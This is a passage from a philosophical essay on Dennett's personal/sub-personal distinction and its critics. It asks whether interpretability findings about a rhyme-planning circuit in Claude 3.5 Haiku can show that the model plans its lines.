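The passage also depends on what gives an event its content, which for Dennett was what the event does in the system and how it came to do it. In one of his examples, three strains of a simple organism are touched. The first backs away, the second only shivers and the third surrounds whatever touched it. If contact usually comes from something harmful, the first strain survives and the third soon dies out. If it usually comes from food, the opposite happens. None of these organisms understands anything, but after enough generations the remaining reaction is appropriate to the usual cause of contact. Dennett thought that learning was a similar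 process of selection inside the brain, where useful connections survive and useless ones disappear. When we ascribe a content to an event, we interpret the event in the light of such a history, and we couldn't find the content as an extra property by examining the event more closely.

Dennett wrote in 1969 that computers were different, because their internal states have only the significance that builders and programmers give them by linking those states to input and output. This suited machines whose programs people wrote by hand. But nobody wrote the "rabbit" feature. It developed in training because it helped the network predict text, a process closer to Dennett's account of learning than to his account of computers. However, he also held that information is stored *for* a system, and not just for its users, only if the system has some use for it and therefore has needs. It is hard to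 say what Haiku needs. A follower of the early Dennett might accept everything the researchers say about the circuit and still deny that "rabbit" means anything to the model.

### Awareness

In the third passage (pp. 118–119), Dennett proposes to replace the ordinary word "aware" with two technical terms. A person is *aware₁* of something only if information about it reaches the part of her that produces speech, so that she can report it. *Awareness₂* does not require this. A driver deep in conversation might steer round a pothole and be unable to say a moment later that there was one. She would have been aware₂ of the pothole but not aware₁. Both terms, Dennett says, "still take persons (or whole systems) as subjects, but have subpersonal-criteria". The driver, rather than any part of her, is aware, but we decide whether she is by looking at how her parts work.

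We could draw the same distinction for "plan" by saying that a system plans₂ if it has a planning mechanism, and plans₁ if what the mechanism represents is also available to whatever produces the system's reports. If the researchers are right about the circuit, Haiku plans₂ its line. Qwen3-32B hardly uses its information about the rhyme at the line break, so it doesn't plan₂ anything at that point. We don't yet know whether Haiku plans₁. Its report of how it did addition was wrong, and someone would have to check whether its reports about rhymes are more accurate.

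On this approach, statement 3 follows from statement 2 if "plans" means plans₂, but only because we have put the bridging premise into the definition. A system can plan₂ without having settled on anything, so people who wonder whether a language model plans the way a woman plans to leave at six can reply that they were asking about something else. Dennett was at least open about replacing the ordinary word, and it is sometimes right to replace a word that conflates two things. But anyone who wants to replace "plan" needs to give a reason to think that it conflates two things.

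Sedivy (1995), in a review with the same title as Dennett's 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, objects to a later and bolder use of this method. In the book, Dennett argues from how the brain is organised to conclusions about what conscious experience is really like, for example that experiences do not occur in the definite order in which they seem to. Sedivy replies that such arguments work only if experiences are identical with brain states, which he had not shown. Her objection applies less to the 1969 passage, because it introduces new words and does not deny anything that people ordinarily say about their experience. The objection does apply to anyone who infers "Haiku does not plan" from "Haiku does not plan₂", or the reverse, without further argument.

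### The committee of little agents

In 1969 Dennett ridiculed explanations that put a little man in the brain to read its signals and decide what to do. Such an explanation assumes the intelligence it is meant to explain. He was equally scornful (p. 87) of theories that replaced the little man with a committee, which he thought made matters worse because there were then several intelligent agents to explain.

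By 1978 he had decided that this was "a big mistake". He now thought that a committee was an improvement if each member did only part of the job and was less clever than the whole, because theorists could then divide the members into simpler ones until a machine could do what was left. Until then, they could describe the parts as remembering, evaluating or deciding. Dennett compared such descriptions to loans of intelligence, which the theorist repays by explaining how the parts work. He took the method from artificial intelligence. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the task among subsystems and describes each as if it were a clerk with a job.

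He used the method himself in *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, which tries to build "a full-fledged 'I' out of subpersonal parts". The paper sketches a person as a set of connected components. One of them, called Control, directs the others and puts a partial record of its goals, plans and intentions into a short-term memory store. When Control has reason to introspect, it sends a question to this store. It may censor the answer, interpret it or draw inferences from it, and may then direct a speech component, called PR, to say something.

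Dennett expected people to object that the Ford Administration was also an organisation of communicating parts with someone to speak for it, yet there is nothing that it is like to be the Ford Administration. He did not deny that this intuition had force, but he hoped that a sufficiently good model would make it go away. He now said that sub-personal theories try to explain the whole person's behaviour as the outcome of interactions between subsystems. This is difficult to reconcile with the passage on pain, where turning to the nervous system means giving up the subject of pain.

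The later paper is easier to reconcile with the passage on awareness, which already makes one kind of awareness depend on a component that produces speech. The paper works out what else would have to be connected to that component. It also separates the information a system uses to control its behaviour from the information it can report. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, knew a great deal that Nessen, the press secretary, could not tell reporters because nobody had told him. If a language model is organised in a similar way, it may have a plan for the last word of a line that controls everything it writes in that line, and still give a worthless answer when asked about the plan.

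Thirty years later, in *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still thought the strategy was basically right, but he regretted the word "committee". It suggests an orderly bureaucracy, as in a computer, where every circuit gets all the power it needs. He had come to think that neurons compete for energy and influence, and are better seen as little agents. He suggested that people may doubt a computer could care about anything because nothing inside it is at risk in this way.

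In the 1970s, after *Content and Consciousness*, Dennett developed the idea of the *intentional stance*, which we adopt when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can adopt it towards a person, a part of a person, a chess computer or even a thermostat, and the test is whether it helps us predict what the thing will do. On this view, it is a small step from "the circuit selects a word" to "the model plans the line". Both are ways of predicting what will happen next, and neither requires the sort of fact that Ryle thought we would never find by looking inside.

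### What the 1969 text commits Dennett to

Hornsby thinks that Dennett was right in 1969 but later abandoned his own distinction. On her reading, the distinction commits us to accepting that personal explanations really do explain, and to not expecting facts about parts of people to answer the same questions. She argues that Dennett gave up the second commitment when he set out to explain the whole person's behaviour through subsystems. He gave up the first when he allowed that we can take the intentional stance towards a chess computer without seriously supposing that it has beliefs, and then treated people in the same way. This leaves little for the personal level to explain, because people are then treated only as if they had beliefs.

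Sam Wilkinson, in a chapter of the collection edited by Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard, gives an example of what is lost on the later view. People with the Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone they love. They are hard to predict, so on the later view they seem to be worse examples of agents with beliefs than a working chess computer. On the earlier view, we can still ask why a man believes that the woman in his kitchen is not his wife. One answer is that she looks exactly like his wife but feels deeply unfamiliar. This makes some sense of him, and a neurologist can then explain why she feels unfamiliar. Wilkinson says we can't appeal to anything like this feeling when a faulty chess computer makes a terrible move.

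The passage on pain and the remark about an actor in an environment support Hornsby's reading. The passages on reasons and awareness are harder to reconcile with it, since they come from the same book and not from the 1970s. She concedes in a note that a charitable reader might find the early account consistent with Dennett's later views.

Drayson reads the text differently. She points out that psychologists in the 1960s were already ascribing mental states to parts of people and getting results, while critics influenced by Ryle and Wittgenstein said this was a mistake. In her view, Dennett introduced the distinction chiefly to defend the psychologists, by making room for a kind of explanation that is about a person's parts and is still psychological. This is a very convincing description of what he was doing by 1978. It fits 1969 less well, because a defender of little agents would hardly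 have scorned the committee. The early book does contain a theory of content for events in the brain, which Dennett describes in his foreword as a theory "at the subpersonal level". He allowed that parts of a person can carry information about danger or food, but not yet that they can act like little people.

Drayson holds that the distinction leaves open how the two kinds of explanation are related. This point does not depend on her account of Dennett's motives, and it has more support in the text than that account does. Dänzer also reads the 1969 distinction as neutral on this question, though not as fully clear. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* goes further and argues that Dennett's book supports several relations: personal-level notions may be independent of sub-personal processes, correspond to them, or change in light of them.

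The three passages differ as the abstract describes, but this doesn't show that all three relations are legitimate, since a first book may contain ideas that don't fit together. The passages may also conflict less than they appear to. The remark about an actor in an environment comes only a page after the passage on reasons, and Dennett evidently saw no tension between them. Perhaps he thought that an event in the man's brain settles whether the man left because of his train, while only the personal explanation shows why leaving was sensible. This would fit Dennett's stated aim of finding scientific conditions for the truth of mental sentences, and Roth's view that Dennett had no wish to reduce or replace those sentences. It fits the passage on pain less well, unless we read "abandon the subject matter" as a remark about explanation alone.

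If this is what Dennett meant, the rhyme experiment could bear on whether statement 3 is true, even though it could never replace an explanation that gives the model's reasons. We would still need to know the conditions under which a model plans, and he does not supply them. To show that a circuit is the wrong sort of thing to settle whether a model has a plan, opponents of the experiment need an argument that covers intentions as well as pains. In 1969 Dennett gave them little more than the remark on page 164.

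## The view that personal explanation is independent of mechanism

Hornsby and the philosopher John McDowell have an argument that covers intentions, because it starts from what it is to act for a reason. They hold that personal-level explanation answers to norms of reason, and that sub-personal explanation can neither absorb it nor take its place. This is the *autonomy reading* of Dennett's distinction. The argument runs as follows:

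1. A personal-level explanation shows that what an agent did was reasonable in her own light, given what she believed and wanted.
2. To show this, the explanation has to appeal to norms of reason, which are standards for what someone ought to think or do given the rest of what she thinks and wants.
3. An account of a mechanism tells us what causes what, and norms of reason have no counterpart in it.
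4. So no account of a mechanism says what a personal-level explanation says.

Suppose the woman who rang her dentist had believed the surgery was closed and nobody would answer. Her call would then puzzle us, and we would look for something else she wanted or believed, or decide she had been absent-minded. If her phonological loop loses a digit, we may also be surprised, but we don't look for the loop's reasons, because losing a digit breaks no rule of reasoning.

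Steps 2 and 3 rest on a contrast that McDowell took from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. As Drayson explains in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Sellars thought that prescriptive principles govern some domains, while causal laws describe what happens in others. He called the former the *space of reasons* and contrasted it with the *space of causes*. Sellars was concerned with knowledge. To say that someone knows a room is warm is partly to say that she is entitled to believe it. A thermometer may register the temperature more reliably than she does, but only she can be asked how she knows and be expected to defend her answer.

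McDowell proposed that beliefs, desires and intentions also belong in the space of reasons. In a passage quoted by Drayson, he says that we use these concepts to make things intelligible by showing them "to be, or to approximate to being, as they rationally ought to be". The word "approximate" allows for ordinary human irrationality. A man can believe that the surgery is closed and ring it anyway, but if nothing he did fitted what he supposedly believed, we would have no grounds for saying that he believed it.

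Someone might object to step 3 that engineers and doctors use norms too. A heart ought to pump blood, and a calculator ought to show 95 when we add 36 and 59. But these are standards for whether a thing works properly, and a failing heart is not being unreasonable. The woman, by contrast, can notice that two of her beliefs conflict and give one up for that reason. This reply is convincing about hearts but less so about a mechanism that compares its own representations and removes inconsistencies among them, which gives opponents of the argument a good point to press.

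The argument also explains why Hornsby thinks talk of wholes and parts cannot fully capture Dennett's distinction. A mass of gas is a whole with molecules as its parts, and physicists explain the two differently, but neither has reasons for anything. She distinguishes explanations by whether they make sense of an agent. An explanation of a whole language model in terms of its training would still be impersonal.

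### What enables a mental state and what constitutes it

Autonomists accept that studying mechanisms has a point. According to Hornsby, McDowell distinguishes what *enables* a fact at the personal level from what *constitutes* it. An enabling condition makes the fact possible, whereas what constitutes the fact is what it consists in. A working phonological loop enables the woman to remember the number, but on McDowell's view her remembering does not consist in what the loop does, because remembering is something that she does.

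McDowell develops the idea in *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994), reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002). He is replying to *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, in which Dennett tried to build a person out of connected components. On Dennett's model, we are conscious of a selection from the information that our parts pass to one another. McDowell objects that when we see a cat, we are in touch with the cat and not with a message about it. He grants for the sake of argument that the visual system detects cats, but he thinks that it really enables us to detect them, and he calls this difference crucial.

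McDowell's main example is the frog. A famous paper on frog vision is titled *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, but Dennett preferred to speak of what the eye tells the frog. McDowell thinks the original title was not wrong. In a theory of the frog's insides, one part sends information to another, such as a part that controls movement. Nothing in that theory yet mentions the frog itself learning anything, so we have to ask how the exchange between its parts relates to the frog.

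McDowell thinks it is confused to call everything about a frog's perception sub-personal just because a frog is not a person. Frogs learn about their surroundings by looking, and he calls this "froggy" involvement with content, as opposed to the "sub-froggy" exchanges between a frog's parts. Nobody supposes that a frog finds out about flies by inspecting the signals inside it. If anything tells the frog about flies, he says, it is the environment.

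To decide what a frog learns, we look at how frogs live and what their eyes and nerves can detect. How they live matters because a creature must be informed of certain features of its surroundings to get by as well as frogs do. From watching frogs eat, we might say that they see bugs. When we discover that their visual equipment reacts to any small moving speck, we say more cautiously that the frog learns, at best, that something bug-like is in a certain place.

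This example gives the autonomist only limited support. It shows that there can be a level of the whole animal without a person, so we can't settle whether a language model plans by pointing out that it isn't a person. But McDowell says only that the frog is informed of things, not that it has reasons for snapping at a fly, so the argument from norms of reason doesn't apply to it. Without that argument, the distinction between enabling and constituting amounts, in the frog's case, to a warning against confusing an animal with its parts.

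The example also shows that we can correct what we say about the whole animal by studying a mechanism. McDowell accepts this, and describes a "perfectly intelligible interplay" between the two accounts, but he denies that it is a reason to mix them together. He is right that the accounts remain different. But if the way a frog's visual equipment works gives us reason to stop saying that frogs see bugs, we have learned something about frogs from their equipment. The content of explanations about the whole frog is independent of its mechanisms, but evidence for those explanations can come from the mechanisms.

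Other philosophers who emphasise the personal level are less willing to attribute it to animals. Elton (2000), in *Consciousness*, argues that consciousness, thought and action are found only at the personal level, and that some non-human animals, perhaps all of them, are merely "sub-persons". He also disputes McDowell's reading of Dennett. He thinks Dennett kept the personal and sub-personal levels sharply apart. Hornsby suggests a distinction between animal and sub-animal explanation, and treats the personal/sub-personal distinction as a special case with its own point. So even philosophers who agree that mechanisms cannot replace personal explanation disagree about what sort of creature has a personal level, and this disagreement bears on whether a machine could have one.

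### Davidson's challenge

When Donald Davidson published *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* in 1963, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* illustrates their view with the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". They thought this sentence makes sense of Gilbert's kneeling, which is all an explanation of this kind has to do, and does not give his decision as a cause.

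Davidson agreed that we explain actions by showing them to be reasonable, but he thought this could not be a complete explanation. Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* quotes him as writing that if we mention only the beliefs and wants that make the action reasonable, "something essential has certainly been left out".

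In an example from Hornsby's *Anomalousness in Action* (1999), Mary and Jane both deliberately fail to answer a question. Both think the question is stupid, and both favour leaving stupid questions unanswered. Mary keeps quiet because the question is stupid. Jane keeps quiet because Jack is in the room, and for reasons of her own she never joins a discussion when he is present. The stupidity of the question makes Jane's silence as reasonable as Mary's, but it explains only Mary's.

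This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that step 1 is all there is to personal explanation. The norms of reason are the same for both women, so we can't use them to determine which reason each acted on. Something must distinguish acting on a reason from merely having it, and Davidson argued that it must be causal. Most philosophers of action came to agree with him, and a 2009 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described the view that reason explanations are somehow causal as still dominant.

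If personal explanations are causal, the study of mechanisms seems relevant to them again. Dennett's 1969 account relied on events in the brain to determine which of a person's reasons were real, and the rhyme experiment might likewise show which of a model's possible reasons was operative.

### Hornsby's answer

Hornsby replies that Davidson accepted two different claims, and that his argument supports only the first. The first is that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation. She accepts this, and thinks that cases like Mary's and Jane's establish it. The second is that reasons are causes. She takes this to mean that the agent's having a reason and her action are two distinct items, and that her having the reason causes the action. Davidson knew that the claims differ, but on her reading he assumed that anyone who accepts the first is committed to the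 second.

Mary stayed silent intentionally, but her silence was not an event. So although her opinion of the question made the difference to whether she answered, we can't describe this as one event causing another. Davidson's slogan oversimplifies even when there is an event. Suppose Mary wants enough light to read by, so she moves her finger, flips a switch and turns on the lamp. She did three things, but there was only one event. She moved her finger to flip the switch, and she turned on the lamp to read. These explanations differ, and there is no single pair of a belief and a desire that we cite whenever we explain the event. Hornsby concludes that what we explain is an agent's doing something, and that we can use the everyday "because" causally without naming an inner item that did the causing.

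In her paper on Dennett, Hornsby goes further and says that mental causation is "on view only at the personal level". She argues for this using Descartes's view that the soul moves the body by acting on a gland in the middle of the brain. When someone decides to raise her hand, her soul must will the hand to move, since people know nothing about the gland. But the soul is next to the gland and some way from the hand. So either it moves the hand directly, which takes a magical power to move things at a distance, or it moves the hand by moving the gland, which requires knowing how moving the gland affects the hand. No rational being ordinarily knows this.

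Hornsby thinks that Descartes's difficulty would remain even if the soul were physical, though philosophers usually blame it on the soul's not being physical. Suppose that when a woman tries to move her hand, her trying is an event in a piece of her brain. We can then ask whether this piece of brain moves the hand directly or indirectly, and both answers are as bad as before, because pieces of brain don't know what affects what. The difficulty arises because the account leaves out the woman, who can simply move her hand when she wants to. Once we include her, nothing puzzling remains. If she gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster, we may know perfectly well that she would have taken a different bus had she thought differently.

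Hornsby is right that we can identify the operative reason without looking inside anyone. To find out why Jane is silent, we could ask the same stupid question when Jack has left, and then ask a sensible one when he is back. These tests can show that what Jane does depends causally on what she thinks, without our having to know where in her brain anything happens. This is a good answer to the suggestion that we must turn to mechanisms to meet Davidson's challenge.

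But her reply still leaves a role for mechanisms. Although there is no event of Mary's not answering, there may be something in Mary that explains why she didn't answer. Presumably her brain differs from Jane's in ways related to their different reasons. If neuroscientists learned to recognise the difference, they might be able to tell which woman was put off by Jack, even if neither would discuss it. Hornsby could call the difference an enabling condition, but it would still be evidence about a reason.

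The dilemma about the hand is less persuasive. A physicalist can say that an event in the woman's brain is her trying to move her hand, and deny that any piece of her brain is trying to do anything. Only someone who tries to move a thing by indirect means needs to know how those means work, and the woman is the one who is trying. Hornsby expects a reply like this and says her point is that such accounts contain no agent. This supports step 4, since a description of the brain that mentions no agent lacks the content of a personal explanation. But it doesn't show that facts about the brain leave open whether an agent is trying.

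### Does it follow that mechanisms settle nothing?

The argument concerns the content of accounts of mechanisms, so applying it to the language model requires a further step, to what those accounts can establish. A film of two people moving pieces of wood around a board contains no statement about whether any move is legal, but anyone who knows the rules of chess can work it out from the film. A bridging premise would play the same role for intentions as these rules. An autonomist who thinks that no mechanistic finding could establish that a system has a plan must therefore show that no such rules connect mechanisms with plans.

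Hornsby describes Davidson as denying any connections between everyday psychological concepts and the physical concepts of science. The volunteer in the memory experiment illustrates the appeal of this view. Her phonological loop is doing the same thing as the caller's, but she differs from the caller in the rest of what she thinks and wants. For any small mechanism, we can probably imagine someone who has it but whose other attitudes make the intention absurd. This is a good reason to distrust a bridging premise about a single circuit. It is a weaker reason to think that no mechanism would be enough, however much of the system it included, and the argument from norms of reason doesn't supply a better reason to think so.

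The distinction between personal and sub-personal explanation doesn't by itself show that personal explanation is independent of mechanism. In *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson objects to philosophers, including Hornsby, who use the distinction to support a separation between the space of reasons and the space of causes. She says this position "requires further argument", since we can accept two kinds of explanation without accepting that one is irreducible to the other.

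This criticism is correct about the label. People sometimes call a claim about a circuit "only sub-personal" as if that settled what the claim could support. The criticism is less effective against Hornsby, who offers further arguments. She also rejects the idea that the distinction comes first and the doctrine afterwards. She says that a philosophical distinction rooted in doctrine "cannot be lifted out of context and continue to do its work". But a reader who doubts the doctrine can still distinguish explanations of people from explanations of their parts, and can ask why the two must be independent. The answer has to come from the argument about reasons or the argument about mental causation, and neither shows that mechanisms can settle nothing.

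Drayson also points out that independent explanations can be about the same things. Davidson thought that personal explanations have their own norms, but that each state they mention is identical to some state that science could describe. McDowell and Hornsby deny this identity. If Davidson was right, researchers who watch the "rabbit" feature become active could be watching a model form an intention, though they couldn't tell this from their description of the feature.

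### What this view implies about the couplet

For an autonomist, the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku can show how planning is possible but never that the model plans. Sub-personal psychology, as Hornsby describes it, studies how we are able to do things that we take for granted, such as recognising faces, calculating and understanding one another's words. The rhyme experiment is research of this kind. If Haiku does plan its lines, the circuit explains how it can, but we need evidence other than the circuit to establish that it does.

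Statement 2, that the circuit selects a rhyme word and builds the line towards it, can therefore be true while statement 3, that the model plans the line, is false. Hornsby would also be wary of moving from one to the other by changing the wording. She complains that philosophers write of "two beliefs producing a third" when they should say that a person reaches a conclusion, and that they then forget they have left the person out. Writing about plans that form inside a model risks the opposite mistake, because it describes an interaction among features in words we ordinarily use for agents, and readers may suppose that an agent has been found.

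The autonomy reading also rules out the common argument that a language model can't plan because it is only multiplying numbers. On this reading, the multiplication is irrelevant to whether the model plans, for the same reason the circuit is. Hornsby says that we have no reason to expect the orderliness of a person's thinking to show up in the machinery that makes it possible. She concludes that *connectionism*, the programme of modelling thought with networks of simple units, does not threaten our view of ourselves as thinkers. If she is right, the fact that a language model is such a network does not count against its having thoughts.

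The frog suggests that this tolerance has limits. Researchers found no sign that Gemma-2-2B was preparing for the word "habit" before it reached the end of its line. If nothing in the model carried information about that ending any earlier, it would be very hard to maintain that Gemma had planned the line from the start, just as it is hard to maintain that an eye that reacts to any moving speck gives the frog information about bugs. A mechanism can be necessary for a plan without being sufficient for one, so mechanistic research may rule out some plans even if it can't establish any. This should trouble a strict autonomist, who wants each level explained independently of the other.

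### Could a model's conduct decide the matter?

If looking inside a model can't tell us whether it plans, we will have to look at what it does. But much of what machines do only resembles acting for a reason. Hornsby says that her word processor behaves as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, though it believes nothing. We can tell because it capitalises the word after an abbreviation even when a capital makes no sense there, and because nothing else it does fits with its having an opinion about what she wants. With people, by contrast, we can apply the whole range of psychological concepts.

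One couplet is not much better evidence than one capital letter. Haiku behaves as if it had decided on "rabbit", but a single line doesn't show whether the supposed decision is connected with anything else. A longer exchange could show more. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a poem for her daughter's birthday and, after the first line, mentions that the daughter's rabbit has just died. An assistant that intended to end the next line with "rabbit" now has a reason to change its mind. We could see whether it does, whether it also avoids related words such as "hare", and whether it still avoids them ten lines later. We could also test its stated reasons, as we tested Jane's. If it says it chose a word because the child likes animals, we can change what the child likes, keep the rhyme the same, and see whether the word changes.

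These tests bear directly on whether the model has an intention, because someone who has one usually gives it up when the reason for it no longer holds. A model that behaved this way across many different conversations would justify using far more of our psychological vocabulary than a thermostat or a chess computer does, and the objection to the word processor would no longer apply.

Even so, an autonomist could decline to count the model's conduct as an agent's. Hornsby describes personal-level states and powers as part of our endowment as "sentient and rational animals". If an agent has to be an animal, a language model can't be one, however well it converses. If an agent has to be sentient, we would first need to know whether the model feels anything, and fluent talk about feelings is poor evidence of that in a system trained on what people write. McDowell's frog raises a similar worry,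 because we judge what a frog learns partly by what it needs to know to live as frogs do. It is unclear what corresponds to this when Haiku writes a couplet, since its survival doesn't depend on finding a rhyme as a frog's depends on catching flies.

A further difficulty remains even if we ignore sentience. A butler in a novel can change his plans sensibly whenever his circumstances change, although the novelist decides what happens. If the network writes the Assistant in this way, the Assistant could also pass every test of conduct. When we mention the dead rabbit, the network receives that information too, and if it writes the character well, the Assistant will respond as a considerate person would.

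Dennett, after the 1970s, could reply that if treating the Assistant as an agent always works, there is nothing more to its being one. Hornsby can't, because she distinguishes really having an intention from behaving as if one had it. She also holds that no mechanism could make the difference, and the butler example suggests that conduct may not reveal it. She would then have to appeal to the kind of being the model is, but she says little about which kinds qualify apart from human beings.

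## Drayson's reading: two kinds of psychological explanation

Hornsby treats the personal level as a special domain, which raises the question of what can belong to it. Drayson thinks the distinction is much more ordinary. In *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, she collects complaints from philosophers who find it obscure, and notes that people apply "personal" and "subpersonal" to states, events, facts and mechanisms as well as to explanations. In her view the words apply primarily to explanations, and we draw the same contrast when we explain ordinary things such as windows.

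Suppose a boy throws a stone and a window breaks. We can explain why it broke by saying that the stone hit it, or go further back to the boy and what made him throw it. This is a *horizontal explanation*, which explains a particular event by earlier events, usually its causes. The name comes from the habit of drawing time as a line from left to right. We might also ask why the glass shattered when a sheet of plastic would only have bent. To answer that, we need to know about the molecular structure of the glass. This is a *vertical explanation*, which explains a thing's capacity or feature by its components. The name comes from diagrams that put small things below large ones.

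Drayson uses "explanation" to mean an account that can be true or false. "A bird flew into it" is a horizontal explanation of the broken window even if there was no bird. She therefore regards her contrast as more neutral than similar ones in the philosophy of science, such as Wesley Salmon's contrast between explaining a thing by its causal history and explaining it by what constitutes it. We can sort explanations into horizontal and vertical without deciding which are true or how the two kinds are related.

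### From windows to people

Everyday psychological explanation is horizontal on this account. The desire and the belief that explain why the woman rang her dentist were there before she dialled. To explain how she can remember a number at all, we need a vertical explanation, which will mention her parts. Drayson identifies personal explanation in psychology with the horizontal kind and sub-personal explanation with the vertical kind. (Dänzer has produced counterexamples to this pairing, but it fits the cases from which she starts.)

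Vertical explanation in psychology used to look impossible. If a theorist describes a person's parts as cells and neurotransmitters, it is easy to see how they could explain a reflex, but not the ability to do mental arithmetic. Some followers of Ryle and Wittgenstein went further and said that anyone who explains psychological facts in other terms has changed the subject, much as Dennett said about pain. If the theorist instead describes the parts as remembering or calculating, the explanation is psychological again, but the theorist seems to be treating a piece of brain like a person. Psychologists in the 1960s described parts in this way anyway, and their method needs a defence.

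### Functional analysis, down to the neurons

The method was *functional analysis*, which explains a complex capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities of components, until only simple mechanisms remain. Engineers can explain a car's fuel injection this way, and biologists can explain how a cow digests grass. According to Drayson, the psychologists J. A. Deutsch and Fred Attneave brought the method into psychology in 1960 and 1961. Most psychologists at the time were behaviourists, who avoided describing anything inside the organism. Deutsch saw that he could describe a system's internal organisation without waiting for neuroscience, because "the precise properties of the parts do not matter" and the behaviour depends on how the parts are related.

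Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, wrote that much of a psychologist's job is to explain how organisms acquire and exercise complex capacities. Analysing a complex capacity into simpler ones makes both easier to explain, because an organism acquires the complex capacity by acquiring the simpler ones and the right organisation among them. On his view, according to *Dispositionalism and dysfunction*, a component's function is its causal contribution to the workings of the system. The components need not be separate pieces of tissue. Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and their parts in cognitive psychology*, describes them as "functionally defined", meaning that we identify them by what they do. The philosopher William Lycan calls them a person's "departments". We can explain each department by its own components, and those by theirs, for as long as we want more detail.

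Drayson's example of seeing depth shows how an analysis reaches its lowest level. Our eyes are a few centimetres apart, so they receive slightly different images, and the difference depends on how far away things are. The visual system matches points in the two retinal images, measures the disparity between them and calculates depth from it.

Working out depth takes two further pieces of information: the separation of the eyes, and the distance to the point they are looking at, which the system can estimate from the angle of gaze. The rest is arithmetic. For small disparities,

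difference in depth ≈ disparity × (viewing distance)² ÷ separation of the eyes

where the disparity is an angle in radians, and the result is how much nearer or farther a thing is than the point we are looking at. With eyes 6.5 centimetres apart, a disparity of 0.001 radians means a difference of about 1.5 centimetres at a distance of one metre, and about 6 centimetres at two metres. A pocket calculator could do this sum, and a calculator doesn't see anything.

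Finding the matching points is harder. One way is to look for edges, where the brightness changes sharply, because the rim of a cup, for example, produces an edge in both images. If the brightness along a row of points is 10, 10, 11, 60, 61 and 61, the differences between neighbours are 0, 1, 49, 1 and 0, so there is an edge between the third point and the fourth. A cell can respond to such a difference if light on one patch excites it and light on the patch beside it inhibits it. Other cells, in the primary visual cortex, receive signals from both eyes, and Drayson's analysis ends with the firing of these cells. We have gone from a person who sees depth to excitation and inhibition without saying that any part of her sees depth.

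Experiments are needed to find out whether the visual system works like this. Drayson claims only that no objection in principle rules out such explanations. Philosophers have raised two objections, one about the words used in these explanations and one about whether the explanations explain anything.

### Whether psychological words apply only to wholes

In a 2003 book, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused neuroscientists of the *mereological fallacy*, the mistake of ascribing to a part something that makes sense only of the whole. They defend the accusation in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) with examples from machines. An aeroplane flies but its engines don't, and a clock keeps time but its fusée (a grooved cone that evens out the pull of the spring) doesn't. In the same way, they say, the student, not the student's brain,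 wakes up and notices what the lecturer is talking about.

Drayson separates two complaints about applying psychological words to parts of a person. The first is that doing so relies on a bad inference from the whole to its parts. Water is wet, but it doesn't follow that its atoms are wet, and a psychologist who concluded that part of a person sees depth because the person does would be making the same mistake. Functional analysis avoids this mistake by giving the parts different capacities from the whole. The second complaint is that psychological words can never apply to a part, whatever led the psychologist to use them. Bennett and Hacker believe this about thinking, perceiving and wanting. They can't derive it from a general rule about parts and wholes, because they accept that a leg can hurt and a head can itch.

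Bennett and Hacker argue that it makes sense to ascribe thought only to something that *could* behave thoughtfully, and that neither an oyster nor a prefrontal cortex could. When a little girl sees the cat run under the sofa, toddles over and looks for it, we can tell from what she does that she thinks the cat is there. A part of her brain can't toddle over, look under the sofa or seem baffled when there is no cat. Bennett and Hacker don't equate thinking with behaviour, since people often keep their thoughts to themselves.

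Dennett's answer to the book appeared in 2007, though Bennett and Hacker already had it when they wrote their reply. In a passage that Drayson quotes, Dennett says that parts of our brains do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and that the likeness justifies "stretching ordinary usage to cover it". He says a part of someone's brain might sort of believe that there is an open door ahead, much as a young child sort of believes that her father is a doctor.

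Bennett and Hacker object by asking whether a sort of belief gives part of a brain a sort of reason for a sort of action. As for the likeness, they point out that brains are also like oceans, since both are grey and have wrinkled surfaces and currents. Their more serious example concerns patients whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained these patients' odd behaviour in experiments by saying that one hemisphere doesn't know what the other has seen. Bennett and Hacker reply that the cut explains part of the behaviour, and that talk of what a hemisphere knows only appears to explain more.

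The joke about oceans shows that likeness alone is not enough. But functional analysis relies on a particular likeness, in what a component receives, what it does with that input and what goes wrong without the component. If we say that the phonological loop rehearses a number, we predict that the woman will lose the number if something stops the repetition, and that she can look for her phone while it continues. We couldn't predict this if we knew only that some part of her brain was active. If "the left hemisphere doesn't know" lets us predict only what we could already predict from the cut, Bennett and Hacker are right about it. But then we have to judge psychological descriptions of parts one at a time rather than dismiss them all.

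Even a useful description can mislead us about what follows from it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had made a similar complaint in 1971. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) explains that Kenny thought misapplying a word to a part led people into fallacious arguments, though it wasn't strictly a fallacy itself. The paper also lists four excuses that Bennett and Hacker allow a neuroscientist: the word may have a derivative, extended, unrelated or metaphorical sense. Anyone who uses one of these excuses can't then draw conclusions that need the ordinary sense. If the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku "selects" a rhyme word only in the sense that one feature comes to have more influence on the output than another, we can't conclude that anything in Haiku considered the alternatives or preferred "rabbit".

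Statement 3, that the model plans the line, is about the whole model, so the mereological complaint doesn't apply to it. Bennett and Hacker also think it is a mistake to ascribe psychological attributes to computers, but they say explicitly that this is a different mistake. They argue that a slide rule doesn't literally calculate the result it gives, because calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules. This objection applies to any claim about what a machine thinks, whatever researchers find inside it. Their own test for such claims is what the whole thing could do, so they would have to settle statement 3 by looking at the model's behavior.

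### Whether inner agents start a regress

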